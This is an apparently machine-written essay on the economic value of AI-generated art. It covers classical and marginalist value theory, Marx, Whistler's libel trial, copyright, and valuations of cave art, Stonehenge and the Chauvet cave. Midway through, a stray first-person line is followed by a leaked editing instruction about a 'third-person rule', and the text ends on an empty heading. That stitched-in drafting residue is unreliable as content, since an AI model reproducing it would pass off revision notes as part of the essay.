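# The economic value of art made without human labour: scarcity, willingness to pay and patronage

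## What do price, value and willingness to pay mean for a work of art?

Machine-made work is an image, text or piece of music that software generates with little or no human work on that particular piece. It costs very little to order. OpenAI's price list *GPT Image 1 mini*, for a model the company has since deprecated, gives a price of 0.5 to 1.5 US cents per picture at low and medium quality. Prices like these have revived an old dispute in economics over whether the value of art comes from the labour behind it, its rarity, or what people will pay for it.

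Part of the dispute is about the word "value", which can mean what a picture is worth to the people who enjoy it, the price it sells for, or the income its maker gets. People confuse the three because they often rise and fall together, but they diverge when copying is cheap.

### Water and diamonds

The Scottish economist Adam Smith distinguished two meanings of "value" in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A thing's value in use is its usefulness to whoever has it, and its value in exchange is the quantity of other goods it will buy. Water is extremely useful but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal. Smith did not really solve this puzzle. As AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on the Value of Art* (2023) points out, he drew no systematic link between the two kinds of value, though he thought usefulness and beauty could contribute to the price of a thing that was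 also scarce.

The solution came in the 1870s, when several economists distinguished the worth of a whole supply of water from the worth of a little more of it. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), the English economist William Stanley Jevons divided a day's food into ten parts. The eater would hardly notice losing one part, would feel the loss of a second, and would starve if the losses continued. Each part is therefore worth less than the one before it. Economists now call the worth of the next portion its marginal utility, and this determines what people will pay for it. Most people have so much water that another glass is worth almost nothing to them. The Austrian economist Carl Menger reached the same conclusion by considering how people use water. In Econlib's summary of his argument, the first pails go to the most important purposes and later pails to less and less important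 ones.

In economics, a thing is scarce if people would take more of it at a price of zero than is available. A painting is scarce as soon as two people want it. David Ricardo exempted rare pictures from his labour theory of value for this reason. Pictures that software produces on request are, like water, hardly scarce.

Jevons thought that people's desire for food and water can be satisfied, but that there is "hardly a limit" to their desire for "articles of taste, science, or curiosity". If he was right, people would go on wanting new pictures long after they had stopped wanting more water. That still would not keep the price of a picture high. When sellers compete, price falls towards marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, however keen the buyers are, and sellers meet the extra demand by producing more pictures.

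### One picture, three buyers

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to have something, whatever the seller asks. Price is what the buyer actually pays. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall observed that price never exceeds a buyer's willingness to pay and seldom equals it, and he named the difference consumer's surplus. In his example, a man would pay 20 shillings for his first pound of tea each year, 14 for a second, and then 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 for further pounds. At a market price of 2 shillings a pound, he buys seven pounds. They are worth 59 shillings to him and cost him 14, so his surplus is 45 shillings.

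Suppose Anna would pay 900 euros for a picture, Ben 400 and Clara 50. There is one original, and the artist sells it at an ordinary auction with rising bids. Clara drops out at 50 and Ben at 400, so Anna gets the picture for about 400 and keeps a surplus of 500. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) states, the bidder with the highest valuation wins and pays the second-highest valuation. This general result goes back to the economist William Vickrey in 1961. An auction price therefore depends mostly on how much the runner-up would pay. If another bidder had been willing to pay 850, the price would have more than doubled, even though the picture would be worth no more to Anna.

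Vickrey's result holds only if each bidder's valuation is private, meaning that it does not depend on what anyone else thinks the item is worth. Art buyers often hope to resell, so their valuations may depend partly on what others would pay. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) illustrates the extreme case with dealers bidding for a raw diamond. Their willingness to pay depends on resale value alone, and the winner may be whoever overestimated it. The more art buyers bid with resale in mind, the less auction prices reveal about how much anyone enjoys the work.

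Next, suppose that anyone can make a perfect copy for 5 cents. A seller who asks 10 cents loses the sale to one who asks 6, so the price falls to 5. Anna, Ben and Clara each buy a copy, for 15 cents in total. Measured by willingness to pay, the picture's total value to those who have it rises from 900 euros to 1,350. The 15 cents covers the copyists' costs, and the artist gets nothing.

In an intermediate case, copying costs 5 cents but only the artist may sell copies, as under copyright. Suppose the artist must charge everybody the same price. A price of 50 euros brings in 150 euros from three buyers, 400 brings in 800 from two, and 900 brings in 900 from Anna alone. The artist therefore charges 900 euros, and Ben and Clara go without copies that they together value at 450 euros and that would have cost 10 cents for both.

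| Amounts in euros | Who has the picture | Total paid | Worth to those who have it | Consumer surplus | Left for the artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original, auctioned | Anna | 400 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| Copies, artist the only seller | Anna | 900 | 900 | 0 | 899.95 |
| Copies, many sellers | Anna, Ben, Clara | 0.15 | 1,350 | 1,349.85 | 0 |

Between the auction and the open market in copies, the price falls by a factor of 8,000 while the picture's total worth rises by half. The artist's income falls with the price. *Bundling Information Goods*, a paper on pricing from the early years of the commercial internet, explains that a price near zero lets everyone who values a copy above what it costs to make buy one, but leaves no revenue to pay for developing the work. The example assumes that the picture has already been painted. If artists would not paint new pictures for so little income,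 that loss could wipe out the gain in total worth.

The total of 1,350 euros depends on two assumptions. The first is that Anna does not care who else has the picture. If 600 of her 900 euros were for being the only owner, the picture would be worth only 300 to her once it was copied, and the three of them together would get 750, less than Anna got alone. Limited editions exist largely to protect this kind of value. The second assumption is that everything else stays the same. Ben's 400 is what he would give for this picture given the other pictures he could have. If thousands of others become free as well, his 400 will probably shrink. Marshall warned that when two goods serve the same purpose, their separate values cannot be added to get the value of both. Adding up such figures over every picture on offer would therefore greatly overstate what they are all worth.

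Something similar happened with recorded music. In *Piracy on the High C's*, Rob and Waldfogel (2004) asked US college students in 2003 which albums they had bought or downloaded and what each was worth to them. Among undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, downloading cut spending on recent hit albums from $126 to $100 per person and raised consumer welfare by $70. Up to $26 of that gain was money the record industry lost. The remaining $44 or more was new value for students who valued an album at less than its shop price. In a later paper, Waldfogel called this the static part of the analysis because it concerns only music that already exists.

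The gap between worth and revenue looks much wider for AI tools. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered US adults who use chatbots a random sum between $1 and $500 to go without them for a month. This measures willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give something up, which is usually higher than willingness to pay. They estimated the consumer surplus of US users at $172 billion a year in March 2026, while worldwide consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion in 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026.

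These estimates are uncertain because the answers were hypothetical and a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. The March average was $124.50 a month, but the median was about $11. The estimates are also weak evidence of how people value art. About 36 per cent of the March respondents used the tools for multimedia, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them and other respondents in how much they valued access.

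### What willingness to pay leaves out

Willingness to pay measures desire backed by money. Clara may love the picture more than Anna does but offer only 50 euros because that is all she can spare. Marshall noted that a pound's worth of satisfaction means much more to a poor man than to a rich one. He thought this was a small problem for goods like tea and salt, which every class bought, but wrote that correcting for it would change "the whole character of the estimate" for champagne or pineapples. Original paintings are surely more like champagne and pineapples in this respect, so the 1,350 euros in the example is only a loose measure of pleasure.

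A buyer's willingness to pay also leaves out the benefits to people who don't buy. In *Heritage Economics*, the Australian economist David Throsby gives the example of pedestrians in Milan who enjoy the sight of the cathedral as they cross the square. Other people value a building they never visit, because they are glad it exists, want the option of going one day, or want their grandchildren to have it. Market prices don't include these benefits. Economists try to estimate them through surveys, for instance by asking residents how much extra tax they would accept to keep a site standing. This extends willingness to pay to people who never buy a ticket, but it relies on what they say they would do.

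All of that is still economic value in Throsby's terms, since it can in principle be expressed as a sum of money. He treats cultural value as a different kind of value, with no single unit. Kaszynska lists the components he has proposed: aesthetic, spiritual, social, historical and symbolic value. A strict economist will reply that anyone who cares about a work's history or symbolism will pay more for it, so willingness to pay already includes these things. Throsby answers that some of them exist only for a group and "cannot sensibly be represented in individual monetary valuations". For example, a national anthem's worth to any one citizen depends on other citizens knowing it too, so it is hard to see what a person would be pricing if asked to value it alone.

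I find no way to settle that exchange with data.

 That last line breaks the third-person rule and should read: "Data alone cannot settle that exchange."

In cultural policy debates, "economic value" can also mean the business that culture brings to a place. Frey, in *What Values Should Count in the Arts?* (2005), separates this "impact effect" from the benefit that people get from the culture itself, whether or not they consume it. A museum can bring guests to local hotels even if they don't enjoy their visit to the museum.

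### What "without human labour" can mean

The label "AI art" covers pictures made with very different amounts of human work, and buyers might reasonably feel differently about each kind. Software can produce pictures continuously, with no human work on any individual piece and nobody looking at them before they go on sale. More commonly, a person types a prompt (a written description of the picture they want), looks at a handful of results and keeps one, which takes a minute or two. At the other extreme, people spend weeks directing the software, rejecting hundreds of versions, combining parts of several and painting over the result.

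US copyright law protects only part of this range. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), protection is available where a human author has determined enough of the expression, for example by creatively arranging or modifying what the software produced. Using AI as an aid does not rule out protection, but prompts alone are not enough, because with current technology they "do not provide sufficient human control" (the report, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025) describes the Office's demonstration, a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the software supplied them, along with an incongruous human hand.

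The legal test for authorship is control, not effort. The Office rejected the argument that repeated prompting is enough to make someone the author, so a person can work on prompts for days without becoming one, even though a photographer can do so in a second. Effort and authorship both matter to the economics, but separately. The hours spent are time the maker could have used for something else, and authorship affects whether the maker can stop others from selling copies at 5 cents.

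Even the unattended stream of pictures depends on a great deal of earlier human labour. People made the images and texts in the software's training data, engineers built the model, and other workers made the chips and run the data centres. Nearly all of this work comes before any particular picture, and its cost hardly changes when someone orders one more. Suppose a model cost 100 million euros to build and produces 10 billion images. The cost of building it averages one cent an image, but producing one more image adds only the cost of a little electricity and wear on the machines. The phrase "without human labour" therefore roughly describes that additional image, but not the 10 billion together. The engineers earn salaries for their work. Whether the artists whose work is in the training data should receive anything is partly a question of licensing, which the Copyright Office left to the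 third part of its report.

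## Does the labour behind a work set its price?

A generated picture takes a few seconds of machine time, while a painted one may take a painter three weeks. Most people would expect the painted one to cost more. Under the labour theory of value, a strict form of this expectation, goods exchange in proportion to the labour needed to produce them. Its two best-known defenders, David Ricardo and Karl Marx, made an exception for the works of great painters. They had goods like cloth and corn in mind. A picture that software can produce by the million is more like cloth than like a Rembrandt, so the theory may suit machine-made pictures better than it suits most art.

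### Beavers, tapestries and rare pictures

Adam Smith illustrated the idea with a nation of hunters. If killing a beaver usually takes twice as much labour as killing a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. This rate holds because hunters can switch prey. If a beaver fetched three deer, they would hunt beavers instead, and the extra beavers would bring the rate back down.

More labour cannot produce another Raphael, and Adam Smith did not explain the price of art by the labour it took. In an essay on the imitative arts, quoted by AdamSmithWorks, he observed that a good painter often finishes in a few days a subject that would take the best tapestry weaver many years. The tapestry usually sells for more, but the weaver earns much less per day. AdamSmithWorks reads this as a fairly explicit denial that labour sets the price. That seems a little strong, since the slower product did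 cost more, and a defender of the labour theory could count one of the painter's days as many of the weaver's. Smith's account of the buyers is harder to fit into the theory. He thought the rich liked tapestry partly because few people could afford it, so the expense of making it increased their desire for it.

Smith came closest to a rule for unique works when he discussed produce that needs a special soil, such as the wine of one vineyard. Its seller can charge the most that buyers will pay. Durán Medraño (2012), in *El valor de las obras de arte desde una perspectiva marxista*, reports that the economist Neil De Marchi infers the same for paintings by old masters, whose supply is just as fixed. Ricardo made this point explicitly soon after Smith.

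In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the economist David Ricardo argued that useful things get their exchange value from scarcity and labour. He held that scarcity alone sets the value of "rare statues and pictures", scarce books and coins, and certain wines. Since no amount of labour can add to their number, he reasoned, their value is "wholly independent" of the labour that originally went into them and varies with the wealth and tastes of the people who want them. Ricardo considered such things a very small part of what people trade every day. He applied his labour theory of value only to goods that human industry can multiply and that producers sell in unrestrained competition.

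A dead painter's canvases fail the first of those conditions. A copyrighted print meets it but fails the second, because only one seller may print more.

Ricardo also defined labour broadly. He thought a working jeweller's day was worth more than a common labourer's, and that the market settled the ratio between them early on and changed it little afterwards. He counted the labour that went into tools too. The value of a pair of stockings includes the work of growing and shipping the cotton, spinning and weaving it, and part of the work of the engineer, smith and carpenter who put up the machinery. A durable machine passes on only a little of its value to each pair.

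### What Marx meant by value

The German economist and revolutionary Karl Marx developed a more elaborate version of the labour theory of value in *Capital* (1867). People often mistake it for the claim that hard work makes things valuable. Marx argued that if a quantity of corn exchanges for a quantity of iron, the two must have something in common, in equal amounts. It could not be their usefulness, because corn and iron are useful in different ways. He concluded that the only property they still share is being products of labour. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk later objected that they share other properties, such as being scarce relative to demand, and that Marx had reached his answer by leaving out goods that nobody made.

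Marx measured a good's value by its socially necessary labour time, the time needed to make it under normal conditions with the average skill and intensity of the day. If value depended on the hours each worker actually spent, he noted, a lazy or clumsy worker would make the most valuable goods. His example was the power loom, which roughly halved the labour needed to turn yarn into cloth in England. Hand weavers still worked as slowly as before, but an hour of their work now produced only half an hour's worth of value. For Marx, then, a good's value depends on the labour needed to make it now, however long it originally took.

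A painter who needs three weeks for what colleagues do in one therefore adds no value in the two extra weeks. Value in this sense also does not measure quality. Marx called an object's power to satisfy a want its "use-value", which he held to be independent of the labour spent, and he added that labour on a useless thing creates no value. The calculation also treats each article as an average sample of its class. That is reasonable for a workshop producing standard views of Venice for tourists, but it is hard to apply to Rembrandt's *Night Watch* because it is unclear what class the painting would represent.

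Marx did not claim that everything sells at its value either. Two chapters further on in *Capital Volume One*, he observed that people can put a price on their conscience or honour, so "an object may have a price without having value". Uncultivated land is another of his examples, since nobody has worked on it. He made essentially the same exception as Ricardo in *Capital Volume Three*, where, while discussing rent on land, he grouped "works of art by certain masters" with antiques as things that labour cannot reproduce. He wrote that their prices may depend on "many fortuitous combinations", and that selling such a thing requires only that somebody can monopolise it and hand it over.

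In the third volume of Marx's *Capital*, even ordinary goods rarely sell at their labour values. Marx held that only living labour produces surplus value, the excess of what workers produce over what they are paid. Machines only pass on the value they already have. Suppose two firms each spend 100 pounds, all of it used up within the year. One spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, while the other spends 40 and 60. If every pound of wages yields a pound of surplus value, their products have values of 120 and 160. The second firm would then earn three times the profit of the first, and investors would move their money until each firm earned 40. Both products would then sell for 140. *Karl Marx and the close of his system* (1898), the translation of Böhm-Bawerk's critique, treats this averaging as a contradiction between the first and third volumes. Marx's defenders reply that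 total value still equals total price, as it does here at 280. On either view, the labour in a product does not directly set its price, even for factory goods.

In his most quoted remark about art, Marx wrote that John Milton produced *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm produces silk, because it was his nature to do so. The remark comes from *Theories of Surplus Value*, a set of notebooks from the early 1860s. Milton later sold the poem for five pounds. Marx called him an "unproductive" labourer and contrasted him with a "productive" hack in Leipzig who wrote books to a publisher's order. Productive labour, in this usage, makes a profit for an employer, whatever the literary merit or price of the work. A singer who sells her own songs therefore becomes productive when an impresario hires her. Durán Medraño adds that Milton's publisher was acting as an old-fashioned merchant, buying the finished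 work cheaply to sell it for more.

In the same notebooks, Marx wrote that the product of mental labour always stands far below its value, because reproducing it takes much less time than producing it did. His example was that a schoolboy can learn the binomial theorem in an hour. By the definition in *Capital*, that hour would be the measure of the theorem's value, so Marx must have been using "value" here to mean the original effort. Under either meaning, the years of work behind a discovery do not set the price of passing it on.

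### Labour already spent

In the 1870s, the economists who explained price by marginal utility argued that past effort cannot fix a price, because buyers value a thing by what it will do for them from now on. Menger's example was a diamond, which has the same value whether somebody stumbled on it or spent a thousand days digging for it. Jevons wrote that labour, once spent, has no influence on the future value of an article.

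Jevons held that value depends entirely on utility, yet he opened his chapter on labour in *The Theory of Political Economy* by granting that Smith's description of labour as the original price of everything was "substantially true". He reconciled the two by arguing that cost affects price through supply, which explains why so many prices follow costs. Suppose a framed poster costs 10 euros to make, including wages, and a sudden fashion pushes its price to 25. Other printers start making posters, the additional ones go to buyers who want them less, and the price falls back towards 10. If a new machine then cuts the cost to 4 euros, the price falls too, although people like the posters as much as ever.

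Under competition, the cost of production still governs the price of anything producers can make more of, at least once they have had time to adjust. Marshall thought it as pointless to ask whether utility or cost determines value as to ask which blade of a pair of scissors cuts the paper. But a high price cannot increase the supply of a dead painter's canvases, except by bringing forgeries and lost works on to the market.

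Living painters fall between the poster and the old master, because they can paint more, but only so much by their own hand. A painter may eventually give up if buyers offer less than he or she could earn elsewhere, which puts a floor under prices. The floor is soft, because many people paint for less than they could earn in an office. There is no matching ceiling, since rivals cannot supply more of that painter's work. Some painters charged by the hour or by the number of figures in a painting, but they still needed buyers who would accept the rate. Labour can also affect demand, if buyers take visible effort as a sign of quality.

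### Two days or a lifetime

In 1877, the critic John Ruskin saw James McNeill Whistler's *Nocturne in Black and Gold*, a dark and nearly abstract painting of fireworks, at a London gallery. He accused Whistler of asking 200 guineas (210 pounds) "for flinging a pot of paint in the public's face". Whistler sued him for libel, and an English court heard their dispute about labour and price in November 1878.

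In Whistler's own account, published in 1890 in *The Gentle Art of Making Enemies*, Ruskin's counsel asked how long the picture had taken, and Whistler said about two days. Counsel asked whether he wanted 200 guineas for two days' labour, and Whistler answered that he asked it for the knowledge of a lifetime. The painter Edward Burne-Jones, testifying for Ruskin, thought the picture was not worth the money, given how much careful work other artists did for less. The jury found for Whistler but awarded him only a farthing, a quarter of a penny. His legal costs helped to bankrupt him the next year.

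Both sides argued from labour. Counsel counted the time at the easel, and Whistler wanted his training included. Ricardo would have allowed something for skill. If a painter trains for 20 years of 250 working days and then paints 500 pictures, each picture accounts for 10 days of training. Adding the two days of painting brings the total to 12 days of labour. But other painters had trained just as long and asked far less.

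The reply that Whistler's days were better than theirs is hard to support without looking at what buyers will pay. If a day of his work counts as 50 ordinary days because his pictures fetch 50 times as much, the labour is being measured by the price and so cannot explain it. Jevons made this objection to labour theories in general. Ricardo's answer, that the scale of skills hardly changes from one generation to the next, works for jewellers, whose trade has a going rate, but reputations in art can change within a few years. Whistler's 200 guineas was only an asking price, and the picture remained unsold for years after the trial. In 1892, an American collector paid 800 guineas for it, although the labour behind it, by any count, was the same as in 1878.

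### Is art an exception, or a kind of landed property?

Modern Marxists have drawn different lessons from cases like Whistler's. The British artist and theorist Dave Beech argues that art is an economic exception because capitalism has never reorganised how it is made. Beech belongs to the Freee Art Collective, which points out in its 2011 manifesto, *Economists Are Wrong!*, that an artist's prices do not rise because studio assistants have won higher wages, or fall because a rival has found a cheaper way to paint. Artists own their tools and their finished work, and the gallery that sells it does not employ them or gain by lengthening their working day. The collective concludes that art is typically not a commodity in Marx's sense, so its high prices are no evidence against his theory.

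If the theory doesn't cover art, as this defence holds, it can't explain the price of art. The collective attributes much of an artist's rising price to reputation, which critics, curators and historians create, and suggests counting their labour too. But there is no obvious rate for converting hours of criticism into money.

The exception also doesn't cover all art. By the collective's test, artists who adjust what they make, and how much, to market demand are producing commodities, and the collective says this has to be checked case by case. Many commercial illustrators, stock photographers and composers of background music would surely not qualify for the exception. Their work is also the easiest to replace with generated images and music.

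Another group of theories treats the high incomes of some artists as rent. Rent is income from controlling a scarce thing, over what it takes to keep that thing in use. Ricardo developed the idea for farmland. If the price of corn just covers the cost of growing it on poor soil, the owner of good soil, where growing it costs less, can collect the difference. The cultural economist Ruth Towse has compared artistic talent with fertile soil. She uses the earnings equation Y = A + aS + bX + u, where Y is income, S is schooling, X is experience and u is everything unexplained. Schooling and experience affect income less for artists than for other workers, and she takes the constant A as a measure of natural talent.

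That interpretation of the constant A is doubtful. If A is the same for every artist in the sample, it cannot explain why one earns more than another, and if it differs between artists, it also absorbs luck and good connections. *Contribución a una teoría del valor del arte* (Durán, 2019), by the same scholar as the 2012 paper, makes a more basic objection. Talent by itself entitles nobody to an income, just as fertile soil yields no rent until somebody owns it. Intellectual property law entitles artists to payment by making them the exclusive owners of what they create. Dealers and publishers then pay them a rent out of the profits from their work. One example is the resale royalty, which in some countries gives an artist a percentage each time a work is resold. Durán criticises Beech for taking the artist's ownership for granted without asking where it came from. He traces it to early capitalism,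 and in the visual arts to the British Engravers' Act of 1735. William Hogarth, who prompted that law, accepted that nobody could own a subject and claimed property only in the labour spent on treating it.

The rent account works well for anything that people can copy. In the earlier example, where only the artist may sell copies, the artist keeps nearly all of Anna's 900 euros because the law shuts out other copyists, and would lose it all if the law changed. Copyright explains much less of the price of a unique canvas. Durán maintains that the art market really trades the right to use the artist's intellectual property, but someone who buys a painting usually does not acquire its copyright, and old masters sell for millions although they are out of copyright. The law also cannot by itself explain why a few artists grow rich, since it gives all artists the same rights.

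### One generated picture

Suppose a company needs a picture of a lighthouse in a storm for its newsletter. An employee types a sentence into an image generator, which returns a picture for about one cent.

Ricardo's law applies fully to this picture as long as several suppliers compete, because anyone can have more pictures made. Its price should reflect the labour behind it, including a share of the work of the engineers and chipmakers. With the invented figures used earlier, that share is one cent, and the cost of running the machines is added to it. In the long run the price has to cover both, or firms will stop building models. But once a model exists, competition can push the price down towards the running cost alone.

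Marx's version gives a similar price and also predicts that comparable pictures made with more labour will lose value. He remarked that if people could turn carbon into diamonds with little labour, diamonds might become cheaper than bricks. An illustrator who spends ten hours drawing a lighthouse is in the position of a hand weaver competing with power looms, and the ten hours count for no more than the minute that the software takes. The same applies to three weeks spent on prompts if a minute's work could have produced the same result. This assumes that buyers regard the drawn and the generated lighthouse as the same article. They may well do so for a newsletter illustration, but they may not for a portrait of someone's late father, and then the value of the hand-made picture doesn't have to fall.

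Full automation creates a difficulty for Marx that Ricardo doesn't have. If machines only pass on their own value, a picture made with almost no living labour contains almost no surplus value, so it is not obvious where the supplier's profit comes from. Under the averaging in the third volume, the supplier would sell above value, like the machine-heavy firm in the example, and draw its profit from surplus produced elsewhere in the economy.

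For Jevons and Menger, labour matters only because it limits supply. The company might have paid 80 euros for its picture of a lighthouse if it had no other way to get one. It pays a cent because suppliers will make another for that price, and the 79.99-euro difference is consumer surplus. OpenAI's prices, around a cent a picture, are consistent with all of these theories, so they cannot show which is right.

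Beech and Ricardo differ more when somebody presents a generated picture as art. Beech treats the newsletter picture as an ordinary commodity, which a firm produces for sale with its own machines and employees. But if a well-known artist selects one generated lighthouse and exhibits it as her own work, he holds that a buyer cannot infer its price from its production cost. Ricardo would agree if she could convince buyers that there is only one.

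On the rent account, the power to refuse access determines who can collect rent. A company with the only good model could charge almost as much for a picture as the next best alternative costs, and most of that price would be rent. The employee who typed the prompt can collect none in the United States, where a prompt alone doesn't earn copyright and anyone may copy the result. Artists whose pictures are in the training data could collect some if the law let them withhold those pictures and developers could not easily do without them. The time the artists spent making the pictures would not affect how much they could collect.

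## Can art have value when nobody was paid for it, or when nobody made it?

People painted in caves tens of thousands of years before anyone had money, art dealers or copyright. Some defenders of art argue that if people made and prized pictures for so long without a market, the worth of art cannot come from payment and will survive even if generated pictures push prices to zero.

Art can have value when nobody was paid for it, because a picture's worth to those who enjoy it is separate from its price. Willingness to pay doesn't require money either, since someone who spends a day painting a bison instead of hunting one gives up meat for a picture. But this argument only separates value from pay, not from labour. Marx also separated value from pay when he compared Milton to a silkworm, yet Milton still had to write the poem, and cave painters worked too, some of them hard. Objects that no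 person made are a better test of whether art needs human labour.

### What the painters gave up

The oldest rock art with a published date is a faded hand stencil on Muna, an island off south-eastern Sulawesi in Indonesia. Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026) gives its age as at least 67,800 years. Researchers overlooked it for years while studying the cave's other paintings, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*. The previous oldest was rock art in Spain, about 66,000 years old, which some archaeologists attribute to Neanderthals. In October 2026, when heat and smoke from wildfires threatened Sulawesi's caves, AsiaOne's *The world's oldest cave paintings in Indonesia under threat of wildfires* (2026) still described their art as the oldest known.

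These are minimum ages, because researchers date the mineral crust that water leaves over the paint, and the paint must be older than the crust. Traces of uranium in the crust turn into thorium at a known rate. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* used a laser to sample tiny spots of crust and date a scene of human-like figures and a pig, also on Sulawesi. The scene is the earliest known picture that represents anything beyond the outline of a hand.

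A hand stencil takes little work. The maker held a hand against the wall and applied pigment around it, which probably took minutes once the pigment was ready. However, Smithsonian magazine's *Can You See the Faded Outline of a Hand?* reports that somebody may have reworked the fingers to look like claws.

The paintings at Lascaux in south-western France, which are roughly 20,000 years old, took far more labour and material. The painters worked where daylight didn't reach, and archaeologists have found dozens of their stone lamps, which burned animal fat that people could have eaten. In one gallery the animals are painted well above head height, and holes in the rock on either side probably held the beams of a platform. Some of the black paint contains hausmannite, a manganese mineral whose nearest known source is in the Pyrenees, about 250 kilometres away. Somebody carried or traded it over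 that distance, unless the painters had a closer source that geologists have missed.

Archaeologists have found no sign that these painters were paid money or sold their work, but nobody can show that they received nothing in return. A group may have fed a skilled painter for weeks, and archaeologists cannot tell a gift of meat from a wage.

### Why they may have painted

The American scholar Ellen Dissanayake treats art as a kind of behaviour she calls "making special". People everywhere decorate, sing and dance on occasions that matter to them, and she argues that the habit evolved because shared ceremonies held groups together. Her theory fits how widespread art is and doesn't require anyone to buy it. But it is so broad that it is hard to imagine a discovery that would count against it. It covers both a painted bison and a wedding cake, and it doesn't explain why people went deep underground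 to paint horses.

Other explanations involve a particular ritual. Early in the twentieth century, the French archaeologist Henri Breuil thought the painters were working magic to bring success in the hunt. But the animal bones at Lascaux are mostly from reindeer, which hardly appear on the walls. Jean Clottes and David Lewis-Williams later proposed that shamans had painted what they saw in trances, partly by analogy with the rock art of the San people of southern Africa. The remoteness of the caves makes some sort of ritual plausible, but the San lived on another continent thousands of years later, so their habits are weak evidence for this particular one.

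According to costly signalling, a theory from biology and economics, the effort and resources that art takes would be part of its purpose. A display such as a peacock's tail is convincing if only the able or the well supplied can produce it. A fine painting might have advertised the painter's skill and spare time, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that art in general evolved partly as courtship. If so, painters should have wanted an audience, yet some cave art is in passages so tight that only one person can see it at a time. Others may have watched the painter at work or heard about it afterwards, but a theory that fits both public and hidden paintings predicts very little.

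If the paintings were signals, a picture that took no effort to make could not have served the same purpose, but if they were props for a ceremony, their origin may have mattered less than what people did in front of them. The evidence is too weak to decide between these accounts.

### What people pay for prehistoric art now

Economists have tried to find out what Stonehenge, the prehistoric stone circle in southern England, is worth to people who mostly don't buy tickets. In 1998, David Maddison and Susana Mourato asked 912 people how much extra tax they would pay for different plans for the A303, a busy road close to the stones, including putting it in a tunnel. Bailey (1999), in *What's it worth to you?*, reports that 42 per cent would pay nothing, agreeing that they had "more important things to think about than a pile of old stones". The rest would pay up to £13 per household over two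 years. That came to £183 million when scaled up to the country's taxpayers, against £125 million for the tunnel.

The academic version is less favourable. Maddison and Mourato (2001), in *Valuing different road options for Stonehenge*, give a net heritage benefit of £114 million. They also found that most respondents preferred the existing roads, which offered an excellent view of the stones, but would not pay to keep them. That is hard to reconcile with Bailey's account. A simple vote could therefore have rejected the tunnel even though the willingness-to-pay figures favoured it, because the people who wanted it were more willing to pay.

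By 2017 the road scheme had changed, and another survey put the net benefit at £1.3 billion, according to *The heritage value of Stonehenge tunnel* (2017). Inflation accounts for only a small part of that elevenfold rise. The transport academic Phil Goodwin objected that people had answered hypothetical questions about hypothetical taxes. In *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin*, he adds that respondents were told the scheme would remove the sight and sound of the road, whereas the official examiners expected permanent harm to the site. The government has since revoked permission for the tunnel. It had spent £179.2 million, and the expected cost had reached £1.4 billion, according to McShane in *Stonehenge tunnel plan officially scrapped after £179,000,000 spent*.

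All of these figures measure the value of quieter surroundings, so they are weak evidence of what the stones themselves are worth. One study in Bailey's list, which comes closer to valuing the art itself, found that visitors to Aboriginal rock paintings in Nopiming Park, in the Canadian province of Manitoba, got $3 to $5 of value per visit from pristine paintings and 30 to 40 cents from defaced ones. Vandalism had removed about nine-tenths of the paintings' value to visitors, although the labour that went into making them was unchanged.

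French courts had to put a price on a painted cave. In December 1994, three cavers found the Chauvet cave in the Ardèche, with paintings more than 30,000 years old, and the state took over the land above it. *Helly et autres c. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2011) records the dispute that followed. The state offered the landowners a total of 31,730 francs (about 4,800 euros), the market price of the surface land. A court agreed in 1997, because nobody had known about the cave on the legal valuation date and the law would have prevented the owners from exploiting it.

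In 2001, an appeal court in Toulouse awarded the owners of a painted cave 87.5 million francs, or 13.3 million euros. Since there was no market in painted caves, the judges based the award on what the owners could have earned from it, for instance by selling images of it, as the state was already doing. They set it at fifteen times the updated value of Lascaux, plus a quarter for the cost of buying replacement property. France's highest civil court quashed the award because a separate lawsuit over who owned the cave was still running.

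In 2007, a court in Lyon started again from the same Lascaux valuation, 1.1 million francs when the state received that cave as a gift in 1972. It updated the figure but left out the multiple, and it refused to count profits the landowners might have made. The landowners also cited a Van Gogh whose owner had won 145 million francs from the state for losing the chance to sell it abroad. The judges rejected the comparison, noting that the painting had later failed to sell at 32 million. The landowners ended up with 767,066 euros.

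The courts in Toulouse and Lyon agreed that the paintings were extraordinary and measured their value the same way, but their awards differed by a factor of seventeen, mostly because they disagreed about how much income the owners had a right to. This income closely resembles the rent on Ricardo's farmland, with paintings in place of good soil. The Art Newspaper (2001) reports that France then changed the law so that landowners no longer own the ground beneath the surface, which would leave them no such rent to claim. The three discoverers did better than most finders. The state paid them 3 million francs in 2000, and *‘Historic’ agreement resolves dispute over Chauvet cave (and replica)* (De Micco, 2018) describes a later settlement that gave them money for image rights and a share of entrance fees.

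Those fees come from a replica. Chauvet is closed to the public, and scientists may work there for at most four weeks a year, according to Cité des sciences et de l'industrie's *Chauvet, l'aventure scientifique* (2025). Lascaux has been closed since 1963. The Chauvet replica opened in 2015 and the newest Lascaux replica in 2016, and each attracts several hundred thousand visitors a year. If 300,000 visitors a year paid an average of 15 euros, they would spend 4.5 million euros, almost six times what the landowners received for the real cave. Some of that money pays for guides and a very expensive building, so the total doesn't measure the value of the paintings, but it does suggest that the compensation poorly reflected how much people want to see them.

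### Makers who never sold

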